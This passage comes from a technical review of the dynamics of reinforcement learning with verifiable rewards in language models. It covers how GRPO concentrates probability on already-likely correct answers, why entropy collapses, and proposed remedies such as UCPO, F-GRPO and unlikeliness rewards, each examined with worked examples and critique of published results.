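without the factor $\pi(a)$. X and Y each gain 0.3 and W loses 0.7. After one step of size 1 the probabilities are 0.740, 0.123 and 0.136, and the ratio of X to Y is still 6. The method multiplies both correct answers by the same factor every time.

The natural gradient is hard to apply to language models. A model's Fisher matrix has a row and a column for each of its billions of weights, so it is too large to invert exactly. Estimating the step from samples would require weighting each sample by the inverse of its probability, which makes updates from rare answers very noisy.

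Maximum likelihood offers a second comparison. Suppose that developers sample answers from the starting policy, keep the correct ones, and train the model to imitate them. X makes up six-sevenths of this data set and Y one-seventh, so the best fit is 0.857 for X and 0.143 for Y, again in the ratio 6. (In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, each correct answer had equal weight in the data, which would bring the two level.)

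The first gradient step towards this fit points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Lochab and colleagues give the gradient of $\log Z$, which equals both the policy gradient divided by $Z$ and the average gradient of the log-likelihood on correct samples. A step of size 1 would lower Y to 0.095. But the data set is fixed, so once Y's share in the model falls below its share in the data, later steps raise it again. If developers instead draw new samples after every step, the target moves with the policy and Y never recovers its share. The rich-get-richer effect therefore depends on training on the policy's latest samples.

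### When the rare answer is missing from the group

The calculations so far use averages, but GRPO samples only a handful of responses per prompt. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so at the first step on a batch the $-\pi$ terms cancel within each group too. An answer's logit therefore moves in proportion to the number of times the policy sampled it, and an answer that was not sampled keeps its logit.

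Y is missing from 43% of groups of eight ($0.9^8$). Suppose one such group has five X's and three W's. If the update is averaged over the eight responses and the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, a step of size 1 raises X's logit by 0.234 and lowers W's by the same amount. This reduces Y's probability from 0.100 to 0.091. With five X's, one Y and two W's, Y's probability still falls, from 0.100 to 0.098. With four X's, two Y's and two W's, it rises to 0.103.

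A correct answer usually loses probability when it is not sampled. Lochab and colleagues state that this always happens, but for small steps it happens only if the correct responses in the group are more probable, on average, than the wrong ones. If the update mostly lowers the probability of a very common wrong answer, unsampled answers gain probability along with everything else.

They also call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below one divided by the group size. This is true only in practice. The policy can still sample the answer occasionally, but each prompt came up just twice in their language-model runs, so it had few chances to do so.

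Their simulation isolates the effect in a policy that chooses among 20 tokens with free logits, three of them correct. They train the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, starting the correct tokens' probabilities in one of three ratios (4:2:1, 1.5:1.2:1 or 1:1:1), with five runs per ratio. In every run with an unequal start, the correct token that began with the highest probability also finished with the highest. The entropy among the correct tokens ended at about 16% of its maximum in the 4:2:1 case and 32% in the 1.5:1.2:1 case, while the total probability of a correct token stayed high.

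The average drift is zero when $p_X = p_Y$, so the exact dynamics would keep tokens that start equally probable at equal probabilities. All five runs from the equal start still collapsed, three onto the first token and one onto each of the others. Chance puts one token slightly ahead, and the drift then widens the gap.

A whole solution is harder to treat this way than a token, because long solutions rarely recur word for word. Lochab and colleagues therefore define an "answer" as a cluster of solutions that use the same strategy. This works if an update that raises the probability of one solution in the cluster also raises the probability of the others, which depends on the network's shared weights.

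*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) looked for this effect in a language model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the attempts by their probability under the original model, then counted how often a correct proof had become more probable by the end of training. Correct proofs near the top of the ranking often became more probable, but the least likely ones almost never did. The paper calls this rank bias. The researchers note that the GRPO objective itself does not favour likely proofs and attribute the bias to the optimizer, which fits the derivation above.

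However, their measurement covers more than the feedback loop on a single prompt. The model saw each theorem only once, so most of the change in a proof's probability came from later updates on other theorems. The result shows that training moved the model towards the kinds of proof it already preferred, but not how much of that shift came from the direct update on each theorem.

### Why a middle group size does worst

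Larger groups miss fewer rare answers, so one might expect them always to be better for variety. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show why the relation is not so simple. A group harms a rare correct answer when it misses the answer and still changes the policy, which requires a mixture of correct and wrong responses. If the rare answer has probability $\tau$ and all correct answers together have probability $Z$, the chance of this in a group of $N$ is

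$$(1-\tau)^N - (Z-\tau)^N - (1-Z)^N.$$

The first term is the probability that a group lacks the rare answer. The other two subtract the cases where the answers in such a group are all correct or all wrong. Very small groups are often uniform and produce no update, and very large groups usually contain the rare answer, so the risk is highest at intermediate group sizes.

To test this, Plyusov and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using five different group sizes. The table shows their averages over six mathematics benchmarks alongside the formula's values for two rare answers, both with $Z = 0.7$. The last column gives the increase in negative log-likelihood on a fixed set of correct solutions that were already rare in the original model, so a higher number means training made them even rarer.

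| Group size | Mixed group misses a 10% answer | Mixed group misses a 1% answer | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Rise on rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Groups of eight did worst on rare solutions and on pass@256, where they fell below the untrained model's 70.5%. The match with the 1% column is partly luck, since the worst size depends on $Z$ and on how rare the answer is, and both vary between prompts and during training. For the 10% answer, the worst size in the table is four. Plyusov and colleagues claim only that the general shape agrees. Another explanation for the smallest groups' good pass@256 is that their policy changed less. Their pass@1 was the lowest of the five sizes.

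A second experiment suggests that the loss of rival correct answers explains only part of the decline in pass@k. The researchers trained a model to find the shortest path through mazes and accepted just one path per maze, so there was no second correct answer to lose. Pass@k still fell during training. Training on some prompts must therefore have hurt performance on others through the shared weights. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. When they compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run, larger drops in the log-probability of correct solutions went with larger drops in pass@128.

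### Three ways to favour rare correct answers

The unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues acts directly on the ranking. It orders the $G$ responses in a group from most to least probable and pays a correct response

$$r_i = 1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G},$$

with $\beta = 0.25$, while wrong responses still earn 0. The likeliest response, if correct, earns about 0.75 and the least likely about 1.

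When most of the group is correct, the update makes some correct responses less likely, although He and colleagues write that correctness still decides the direction in which each response's probability moves. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least likely, the mean reward is about 0.84. The twelve most likely correct proofs receive less than that, so the update lowers their probability. This may help explain why one version of the method reversed the rank bias and favoured unlikely proofs.

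Over one pass through the training theorems, the original model solved 7,707 of 9,600 with 32 attempts each. Training with ordinary GRPO raised the count to 7,860, and training with the unlikeliness reward raised it to 8,023. The unlikeliness run also used a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model, which could account for part of the difference. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone kept pass@k from deteriorating but did not improve it much. Taking two gradient steps per batch instead of one, with the ordinary reward, raised the count to 8,008, and combining the extra step with the unlikeliness reward raised it to 8,065. The researchers explain the effect of the extra step by suggesting that likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, so later steps act on the rarer ones. The extra step added about 70 seconds to a 190-second cycle.

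However, pass@1 and pass@2 fell slightly. In a larger run, the combined method raised pass@128 on held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained version of the model. On miniF2F, a standard theorem-proving benchmark, the combined method reached 50.6% and DeepSeek's version 51.2%. The reported spreads are as large as 0.9 points, so the two models are about equal.

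Uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, aims for equal probability on all correct answers. Let $q$ be the policy's distribution among correct answers only, which is 0.857 for X and 0.143 for Y, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution over the same answers. The objective is

$$\log Z - \tau\,\text{KL}(u \,\|\, q),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from uniform and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The uniform target is the safest choice if some correct answers might later stop working, because it limits how much an adversary could remove. The researchers also claim that a small entropy bonus would single out the same policy, with no probability at all on wrong answers. That overstates it. As Mei and colleagues showed, the best policy under an entropy bonus is a softmax of the rewards, which is uniform among correct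 answers but leaves every wrong answer a little probability.

The gradient gives each correct answer a weight of $(1-\tau)q + \tau u$. With free logits, the log-ratio of X to Y then changes by

$$\eta\,(q_X - q_Y)(1 - \tau - Z).$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the value used in training, the gap widens until the policy is 80% accurate and then shrinks. In practice the method multiplies GRPO's positive advantages by these weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. This is not quite equivalent, though Lochab and colleagues present it as such. The advantages still sum to zero, so the $-\pi$ terms that would have pulled X back cancel, and the gap keeps growing. At $\tau = 0.2$, this version slows the divergence by at most about a fifth.

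The results are nevertheless fairly consistent. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO (%) | pass@1, UCPO (%) | pass@64, GRPO (%) | pass@64, UCPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The largest gain for a single model in the paper's summary, 10 points on the AIME 2024 contest, amounts to three problems out of 30. But the average share of a correct solution's mathematical expressions that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215, which supports the intended mechanism.

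F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group with $k$ correct responses out of $N$ by $(1 - k/N)^\gamma$, which does not change their relative sizes within the group. The idea is borrowed from a method for detecting objects in images. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven correct responses out of eight keeps 35% of its usual weight, and one with a single correct response keeps 94%.

With free logits, this weighting cannot keep X from displacing Y on any one prompt. A group's correct responses split 6 to 1 between X and Y on average, however many there are, so the weight shrinks the average logit changes of X, Y and W by the same factor. The policy follows the same path as in the table of accuracies above, but more slowly. Any benefit must come from moving less far along that path on easy prompts, or from reducing the effect of those prompts on the others.

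With groups of eight, the weighting raised pass@256 for Qwen2.5-7B from 64.1% to 70.3%, about what GRPO reached with groups of 32. It also raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Plyusov and colleagues tried nine combinations of model and training method, and average pass@256 on mathematics improved in all of them, by a mean of 3.9 points.

The most useful control for F-GRPO is a GRPO run with a lower learning rate, chosen to match the average shrinkage of the advantages. This run scored 69.2% on mathematics, so smaller steps alone account for 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained there. The weighting itself contributed more on tasks outside mathematics, where GRPO scored 55.9%, the low-rate run 57.9% and F-GRPO 63.3%.

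There is little evidence comparing the remedies. In the same setting, the unlikeliness reward scored 69.1% on mathematics, close to the low-rate run. Differential smoothing, which adjusts rewards according to a response's log-probability, beat F-GRPO with 73.8% but had a lower pass@1. Lochab and colleagues found that UCPO beat F-GRPO by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average pass@64 for all three models. Each team ran the rival methods itself, and differences of this size could easily depend on tuning.

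### Does concentration destroy accuracy?

In the three-answer example, concentration on X reduces variety, but accuracy still approaches 100%. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that concentration eventually ruins accuracy too. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five methods, including GRPO and DAPO, and saw accuracy fall abruptly after a long period of improvement.

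Their analysis assigns two responses to the same strategy if an update that raises the probability of one also raises that of the other, and if both react almost identically to updates on the remaining responses. On the MATH-500 benchmark, pairs of solutions that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different ones. This is evidence for treating an answer as a cluster of solutions.

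Their first theorem states that GRPO and two of its relatives will, with high probability, put nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy. The concentration sets in after far fewer steps than a response has tokens and lasts until step $1/\eta$. The theorem assumes more than practice grants:

- It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually use Adam. Huang and colleagues say that standard configurations meet their conditions on the learning rate, but a rate chosen for Adam means something else under plain gradient descent.
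- It assumes that the sampling policy is updated after every step, whereas DAPO took sixteen steps per batch.
- At a learning rate of one millionth, the period it covers is a million steps. The run by Nguyen and colleagues lasted 500.

The speed is also surprising, because with free logits and that learning rate, a thousand steps would raise the log-ratio of X to Y by only 0.00015. The theorem therefore holds only if the coupling through shared weights is thousands of times stronger than this. It also applies to arbitrarily fine definitions of a strategy, down to single wordings. Taken literally, it implies that the model becomes almost deterministic within a few hundred steps of training on thousand-token responses.

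The link from concentration to failing accuracy is weaker still. A second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy. Omitting a small correction to the exponent, this minimum is on the order of $m N^{P}$, where $N$ is the number of test problems, $P$ is the accuracy and $m$ is the smallest number of strategies that any problem starts with. For 500 problems, an accuracy of 70% and the researchers' estimate of $m = 4$, it is about 310, up to an unspecified constant. The researchers count strategies separately for each problem, so one correct strategy per problem would give 500. A policy can therefore be fully concentrated on every problem and still satisfy the bound.

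The theorem also assumes that a response to one problem rarely gives the right answer to another. This assumption fails for GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and the researchers cite that as the reason concentration need not cause a collapse there.

Their measurements are more convincing than the proof. They track how closely the logit gradients of the responses in a group align, using an index that equals 1 when the gradients are unrelated and the group size when they are identical. Before accuracy fell, the index rose above 1.013, a threshold set on models before reinforcement learning. In the GRPO run they show, this happened early in training, well before the fall, so the index gives little idea of when accuracy will fall.

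To prevent the collapse, Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning. Another language model writes four solution strategies for each training problem, the policy attempts the problem with each, and a penalty discourages any strategy from growing faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best baseline, and its accuracy stayed stable during training. Adding the strategies to the baselines without the penalty brought little or no gain. The penalty therefore seems to matter, but Mesh Learning's success does not establish that the loss of strategies caused the original collapse.

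## Which updates lower entropy

A policy loses entropy when one correct answer displaces another. It also loses entropy when a wrong answer disappears, which is the purpose of the training. Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on the sign of the advantage and on how probable the sampled token was compared with the alternatives.

### The entropy change from one token

Raising the logit $z_v$ by a small amount changes the probability of each token $b$ at the rate $\pi(b)(\mathbf{1}[b=v]-\pi(v))$. Inserting this into the derivative of $H = -\sum_b \pi(b)\log\pi(b)$ gives, after some cancellation,

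$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -u_v, \qquad u_v = \pi(v)\big(\log \pi(v) + H\big).$$

The average log-probability is $-H$, so the bracket compares the token's log-probability with the average. Drawing token $c$ moves every logit, by $\eta A(e_c - \pi)$. Adding up the effects gives the first-order change in entropy,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,\Phi(c), \qquad \Phi(c) = u_c - \sum_v \pi(v)\,u_v,$$

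as Wang, Steeves and Liu show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026). *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same split, into the advantage and a factor that depends only on the token and the distribution it came from.

The table shows the formula's results for the three answers, with $\eta = 1$. The fourth column gives the change for an advantage of +1, and the last two columns use the actual advantages.

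| Answer | Probability | $u$ | Change at $A = +1$ | Actual advantage | Change per draw | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 0.6 | 0.232 | −0.134 | +0.3 | −0.040 | −0.024 |
| Y (correct) | 0.1 | −0.140 | +0.238 | +0.3 | +0.071 | +0.007 |
| W (wrong) | 0.3 | −0.092 | +0.190 | −0.7 | −0.133 | −0.040 |

Per unit of advantage, rewarding X lowers entropy by about 0.13 nats and rewarding Y raises it by about 0.24. Penalising W reverses the sign in its row, so it lowers entropy by about 0.19. The last column sums to about −0.06, which is the first-order estimate of the average change. A full average step of size 1 lowers entropy by 0.07, from 0.898 to 0.829, so the estimate is fairly close even for a step this large.

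### Four cases, and the line between common and rare

The formula gives four cases.

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names four kinds of update: exploitation raises the probability of a common token, exploration raises that of a rare token, suppression lowers that of a rare token, and error-correction lowers that of a common token. In the example, the update to X is exploitation, the update to Y is exploration, and the update to W is suppression. If X had been wrong, penalising it would have been error-correction and would have raised entropy by 0.13 nats per unit of advantage.

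Whether a token counts as common depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. A token with a probability of 0.3 is rare if a single alternative has the other 0.7, but common if seventy alternatives have 0.01 each. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold at $p = e^{-H}$. A distribution with entropy $H$ is as uncertain as a choice among $e^H$ equally likely options, each with probability $e^{-H}$, and a token is common if its probability is higher than that. For the three answers, the threshold is 0.41.

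That rule is exact when only one logit changes. The policy gradient also moves the other logits, and this raises the line to the probability at which $\Phi$ is zero:

$$p\,(\log p + H) = \sum_v \pi(v)\,u_v.$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of $\pi$ and $\log\pi$ under the policy. It can't be negative, because $\log\pi$ increases with $\pi$, so the true line is never below $e^{-H}$. For the three answers, the true line is at 0.50.

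The single-logit rule and the exact calculation can disagree about whether an update raises or lowers entropy. Suppose the four possible first words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the single-logit rule, the threshold is 0.28, so rewarding the word at 0.3 should lower entropy slightly. The exact threshold is 0.32, and rewarding that word raises entropy by 0.019 nats per unit of advantage.

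At confident positions, updates have very unequal effects on entropy. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and its only alternative has 0.01, rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by just 0.0009 nats per unit of advantage. Updating on the alternative changes entropy by 0.09 nats, upwards if the token is rewarded and downwards if it is penalised.

### The average change as a covariance

For any small change in the logits, whatever caused it, the entropy change is $-\sum_v u_v \Delta z_v$. Because $\log\pi(v) + H$ is the log-probability minus its average, this sum is a covariance under the policy:

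$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big).$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, insert the average logit changes of the two algorithms compared earlier. The plain policy gradient changes a logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$ and the natural policy gradient by $\eta A(a)$, so

$$\Delta H_{\text{plain}} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\, \pi(a)A(a)\big), \qquad \Delta H_{\text{natural}} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\, A(a)\big).$$

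Entropy falls when the probable actions also have high advantages. In the example, the plain form gives −0.057, the same as the total in the table, and the natural form gives −0.092.

The natural gradient never changes the ratio of X to Y, so it lowers entropy only by moving probability away from W. A policy that follows it ends with X at 0.857, Y at 0.143 and an entropy of 0.41 nats. Under the plain gradient, entropy falls from the same starting value of 0.90 nats toward zero. About half of that drop comes from removing the wrong answer, and the rest comes from X displacing Y.

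### Why a mostly correct policy keeps losing entropy

When a policy is mostly right, its common answers tend to have positive advantages and its wrong answers tend to be rare. Reinforcing a common answer and penalizing a rare one both lower entropy. In the example, the policy draws X 60% of the time and W 30%, so 90% of draws lower entropy. When accuracy reaches 90%, with X at 0.823, Y at 0.077 and W at 0.10, 92% of draws lower entropy and the expected change in entropy per step is −0.041.

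Rarer draws have larger effects on entropy, so the frequency of each draw doesn't determine the average change by itself. If all three answers had an advantage of +1, draws of X would cut entropy by $0.6 \times 0.134 = 0.081$ per step on average, and draws of Y and W would together add the same amount, because the average of $\Phi$ under the policy is always zero. Entropy falls on average only because more probable answers tend to have higher advantages.

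The updates have the opposite effect on entropy when the policy is mostly wrong. With X at 0.06, Y at 0.01 and W at 0.93, the common answer has a negative advantage and the rare ones have positive advantages, and entropy rises by 0.022 per unit step. Training on a problem that the model usually gets wrong should therefore raise entropy at first and lower it later. Cui and colleagues measured smaller covariances on harder prompts than on easier ones, as this account predicts.

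### Tests of the covariance account

Cui and colleagues tested the plain form on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model with GRPO without PPO's clipped objective, so that the samples always came from the current policy. They treated each whole response as one action, computed the covariance within each prompt's group, and averaged over prompts. The covariance was large at the start, when entropy was falling fast. Later, both the covariance and the rate of entropy decline settled at lower levels. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and entropy kept falling.

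The claim that the two quantities match exactly is too strong. The covariance was computed from each response's log-probability divided by its length, whereas the entropy was averaged over tokens. The two curves matched only in shape, and many quantities shrink during training.

Hao and colleagues made a harder test, comparing predicted and measured entropy changes token by token. They derived their own estimate, in which a token's contribution is proportional to

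$$-\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{clip}}\,A\,p\,(1-p)\,(\log p + H).$$

The formula has four factors:

- whether clipping has removed the token's gradient ($\mathbb{I}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 if it has and 1 otherwise);
- the advantage;
- the token's probability;
- the entropy at that position.

Because of the last factor, entropy tends to change more, in either direction, at positions where it is already high. Hao and colleagues confirmed this over the first 50 training steps. When they intervened separately on the tokens in each of the four cases, entropy moved as predicted.

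The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the measured changes on three Qwen models.

| Model | Cui et al., Pearson | Cui et al., rank | Hao et al., Pearson | Hao et al., rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Math-7B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The covariance estimate was almost useless at this level. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the queries in a batch. For individual tokens, Cui and colleagues subtract the average log-probability of the whole batch, although the theory calls for the average at the token's own position. Subtracting the batch average gives the same result for a token with probability 0.3 whether it has one strong rival or seventy weak ones. The failure therefore probably comes from this shortcut and not from the theorem.

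The estimate of Hao and colleagues is also flawed, because it counts only the change in the sampled token's own logit. It gets the direction right for all three answers but gives 0.09 instead of 0.13 for X, 0.13 instead of 0.24 for Y, and 0.06 instead of 0.19 for W. With a Pearson correlation of 0.42, it accounts for less than a fifth of the variance. Updates at other positions, acting through the shared weights, may well account for much of the rest.

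The closest numerical agreement between predicted and measured entropy changes comes from Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR methods and saved checkpoints during training. For each pair of adjacent checkpoints, they measured the change in every logit on a fixed set of prompts and used the covariance to predict the change in entropy. The predicted sign was correct in 42 of 44 transitions. The fit between predictions and measurements had an $R^2$ of 0.937 and a slope of 0.993, and the median relative error was 12.7%.

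This is strong evidence that the first-order formula works over the distance between checkpoints. But Yu and colleagues used measured logit changes, so the result doesn't depend on what caused them. The test supports $-\text{Cov}(\log\pi, \Delta z)$ but leaves open whether advantages predict $\Delta z$. It also covered only one seed and one model family.

Yu and colleagues also found that the contributions that lower entropy are concentrated in far fewer tokens in wrong responses than in correct ones. In wrong responses from the trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 13% in correct responses. These ranges exclude GTPO, a method for which tied values distort the count, and one failed training run of another method. One would expect this difference from the four cases, because most tokens in any response are common ones.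 Raising their probability in a correct response lowers entropy a little at many positions, while in a wrong response only the few rare tokens lower it.

### Do positive advantages cause the fall?

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, taking four gradient steps per batch. They also did one run that kept only the tokens with non-negative advantages and another that kept only those with non-positive advantages. The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

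| Tokens used | Entropy | Accuracy, mean of 64 samples (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast between positive and negative advantages in their runs. The result seems solid, but Jin and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They reason that likely tokens are sampled more often, so positive advantages raise their probability and negative ones lower it. As the sum for X, Y and W showed, the frequent small cuts and occasional large gains add up to zero when the advantage does not depend on the token.

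More generally, the sign of the advantage shouldn't matter on average, because a baseline does not change the direction of the average update. Apart from the step size, with rewards of 1 and 0, training only on correct responses is the same as using a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong ones is the same as using a baseline of 1. In the three-answer example, the correct answers contribute −0.017 to the expected entropy change and the wrong answer contributes −0.040, so both lower entropy.

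The opposite outcomes must therefore come from something the on-policy average leaves out. Each batch was used for four steps, so the later steps trained on slightly stale samples and clipping could take effect. Clipping removes different tokens for positive and negative advantages. Sampling noise and Adam may also contribute, as may a mismatch between the distribution that generates the text and the one the gradient formula uses.

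### Sampling from a different distribution

Text-generation software often modifies the policy's probabilities before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A sampling temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it.

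If the learner still differentiates the unmodified $\log\pi$, the samples come from a different distribution, $\mu$, and a baseline can change the average update. Adding a constant $c$ to every advantage changes the logits at a position by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

on average, which is zero only if $\mu = \pi$. A positive constant pulls the policy towards the sampler's distribution, and a negative one pushes it away.

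Suppose the sampler keeps only the top two of the three answers, so it draws X with probability 0.667, W with probability 0.333, and never draws Y. If every draw has an advantage of +1, the update raises X's logit by 0.067 and W's by 0.033 and lowers Y's by 0.1, which cuts entropy by 0.026 nats. If every draw has an advantage of −1, entropy rises by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues' sign law generalises this. They call a sampler sharper than the policy if the ratio $\mu/\pi$ never falls as a token's probability rises. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 all qualify. Under a sharper sampler, a positive constant lowers entropy to first order and a negative one raises it. Under a flatter sampler, such as a temperature above 1, both effects reverse. A temperature above 1 combined with truncation is neither sharper nor flatter, and its effect depends on the policy.

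With a truncated sampler, training on positive advantages alone should therefore lower entropy, and training on negative advantages alone should raise it. Jin and colleagues saw this contrast, but the law explains it only if their sampler was sharper than their policy.

### Masked and failed answers

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but many implementations average the loss over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. This can leave a nonzero constant for the sampler to act on, the net advantage $N$, which is the average advantage weighted by response length. If the baseline is the group mean and every response is included, $N$ equals the covariance of reward and length divided by the mean length. Long responses fail more often, so $N$ is usually negative.

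Whether an update raises or lowers entropy can depend on how developers treat over-length answers, which reach the generation limit before giving a final answer. Some developers count these answers as failures and train on them. Others mask them, leaving them out of the loss. In the version of masking that Wang and colleagues study, the masked answers still enter the baseline with a reward of zero.

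For example, a group of eight responses might contain four correct and two wrong responses of 500 tokens each, and two that reach a 2,000-token limit. The mean reward is 0.5, so every token in a correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and every other token has an advantage of −0.5.

| Over-length responses | Tokens at +0.5 | Tokens at −0.5 | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 2,000 | 5,000 | −0.21 |
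| Masked | 2,000 | 1,000 | +0.17 |

Under top-k or top-p sampling, the first group pushes entropy up through this term and the second pushes it down. With exact sampling, $\mu = \pi$ and the term is zero. The term would keep its sign if developers dropped the masked responses before computing the baseline.

Setting $N$ to zero does not remove the whole drift. Wrong responses tend to pass through less confident positions, where truncation discards more probability and the push away from the sampler is stronger. That push flattens the policy further, so truncation discards still more and the drift accelerates. A pull towards the sampler sharpens the policy instead, so truncation discards less and the drift slows.

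### Results with 2 and 9 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems for 15 steps, sampling with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. They measured entropy on responses to 64 held-out prompts. Masking gave a net advantage of about +0.30 and lowered entropy, while counting failures gave about −0.08 and raised it. The entropy of the two runs diverged by 0.021 nats per step, or about 0.3 nats over the 15 steps. With exact sampling, the difference was 3% as large and had the opposite sign. At a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, masking raised entropy and counting failures lowered it, as the law predicts for a flatter sampler.

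Another 21 runs differed only in how much the advantages in each group were shifted. Entropy changed linearly with the net advantage under truncated sampling but showed no clear response to it under exact sampling.

Importance ratios, the usual correction for samples from another distribution, removed only 2% of the difference between masking and failing. Under truncation, $\pi/\mu$ equals the total probability of the tokens the sampler keeps, which is the same number for each of them, so multiplying by it shrinks the drift slightly but cannot change its direction. Taking four clipped updates per batch made the difference seven times as large. Computing the learner's probabilities over the same truncated set of tokens removed the difference, because the learner and sampler then use the same distribution.

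In longer runs of the 2B model with over-length answers counted as failures, the feedback pushed entropy past 0.5 nats at step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems was zero by step 50. Setting the net advantage to zero delayed the rise by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it. With the truncated learner, entropy stayed bounded and accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps. Masking reduced entropy to 0.07 nats over the same period.

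The 9B experiments continued an earlier run of a model distilled from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. That run had included 20 steps with the sampler mismatch. All versions counted over-length answers as failures and also penalized long answers. The table gives averages over four seeds after ten more steps. Accuracy before those steps was 78.7%.

| Sampling and learner | Net advantage set to zero | Held-out accuracy (%) | Entropy change (nats) |
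|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, ordinary learner | No | 75.3 | +0.215 |
| Truncated sampling, ordinary learner | Yes | 83.5 | +0.016 |
| Truncated sampling, truncated learner | No | 84.2 | +0.035 |
| Exact sampling | No | 84.0 | +0.007 |
| Exact sampling | Yes | 84.2 | +0.009 |

Changing the baseline added 8.2 points under truncated sampling and 0.2 under exact sampling, which is good evidence that the mismatch was the cause. The gains over the starting accuracy are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may be recovery from damage done in the earlier run, and that the starting accuracy comes from a single evaluation with a standard error of about 2.4 points.

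The theory in this preprint, dated 30 October 2026, predicts the direction of the entropy change after a small, plain gradient step better than it predicts the size of the effect in practice. On a third model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the signs were the same, but entropy responded only about an eighth as strongly to a predicted drift of similar size. It is also unclear how many published runs the mismatch affected. In the researchers' survey of training software and technical reports, 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training used a mismatched sampler without correcting for it.

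## Entropy collapse in training runs and what it costs

Most of the entropy disappears early in training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, taking eight gradient steps on each batch. Average token entropy started at about 0.25 nats, fell sharply within 50 training steps and was soon close to zero. Entropy followed almost the same curve in another run that took only one gradient step per batch, at a learning rate 2.8 times as high.

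Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%.

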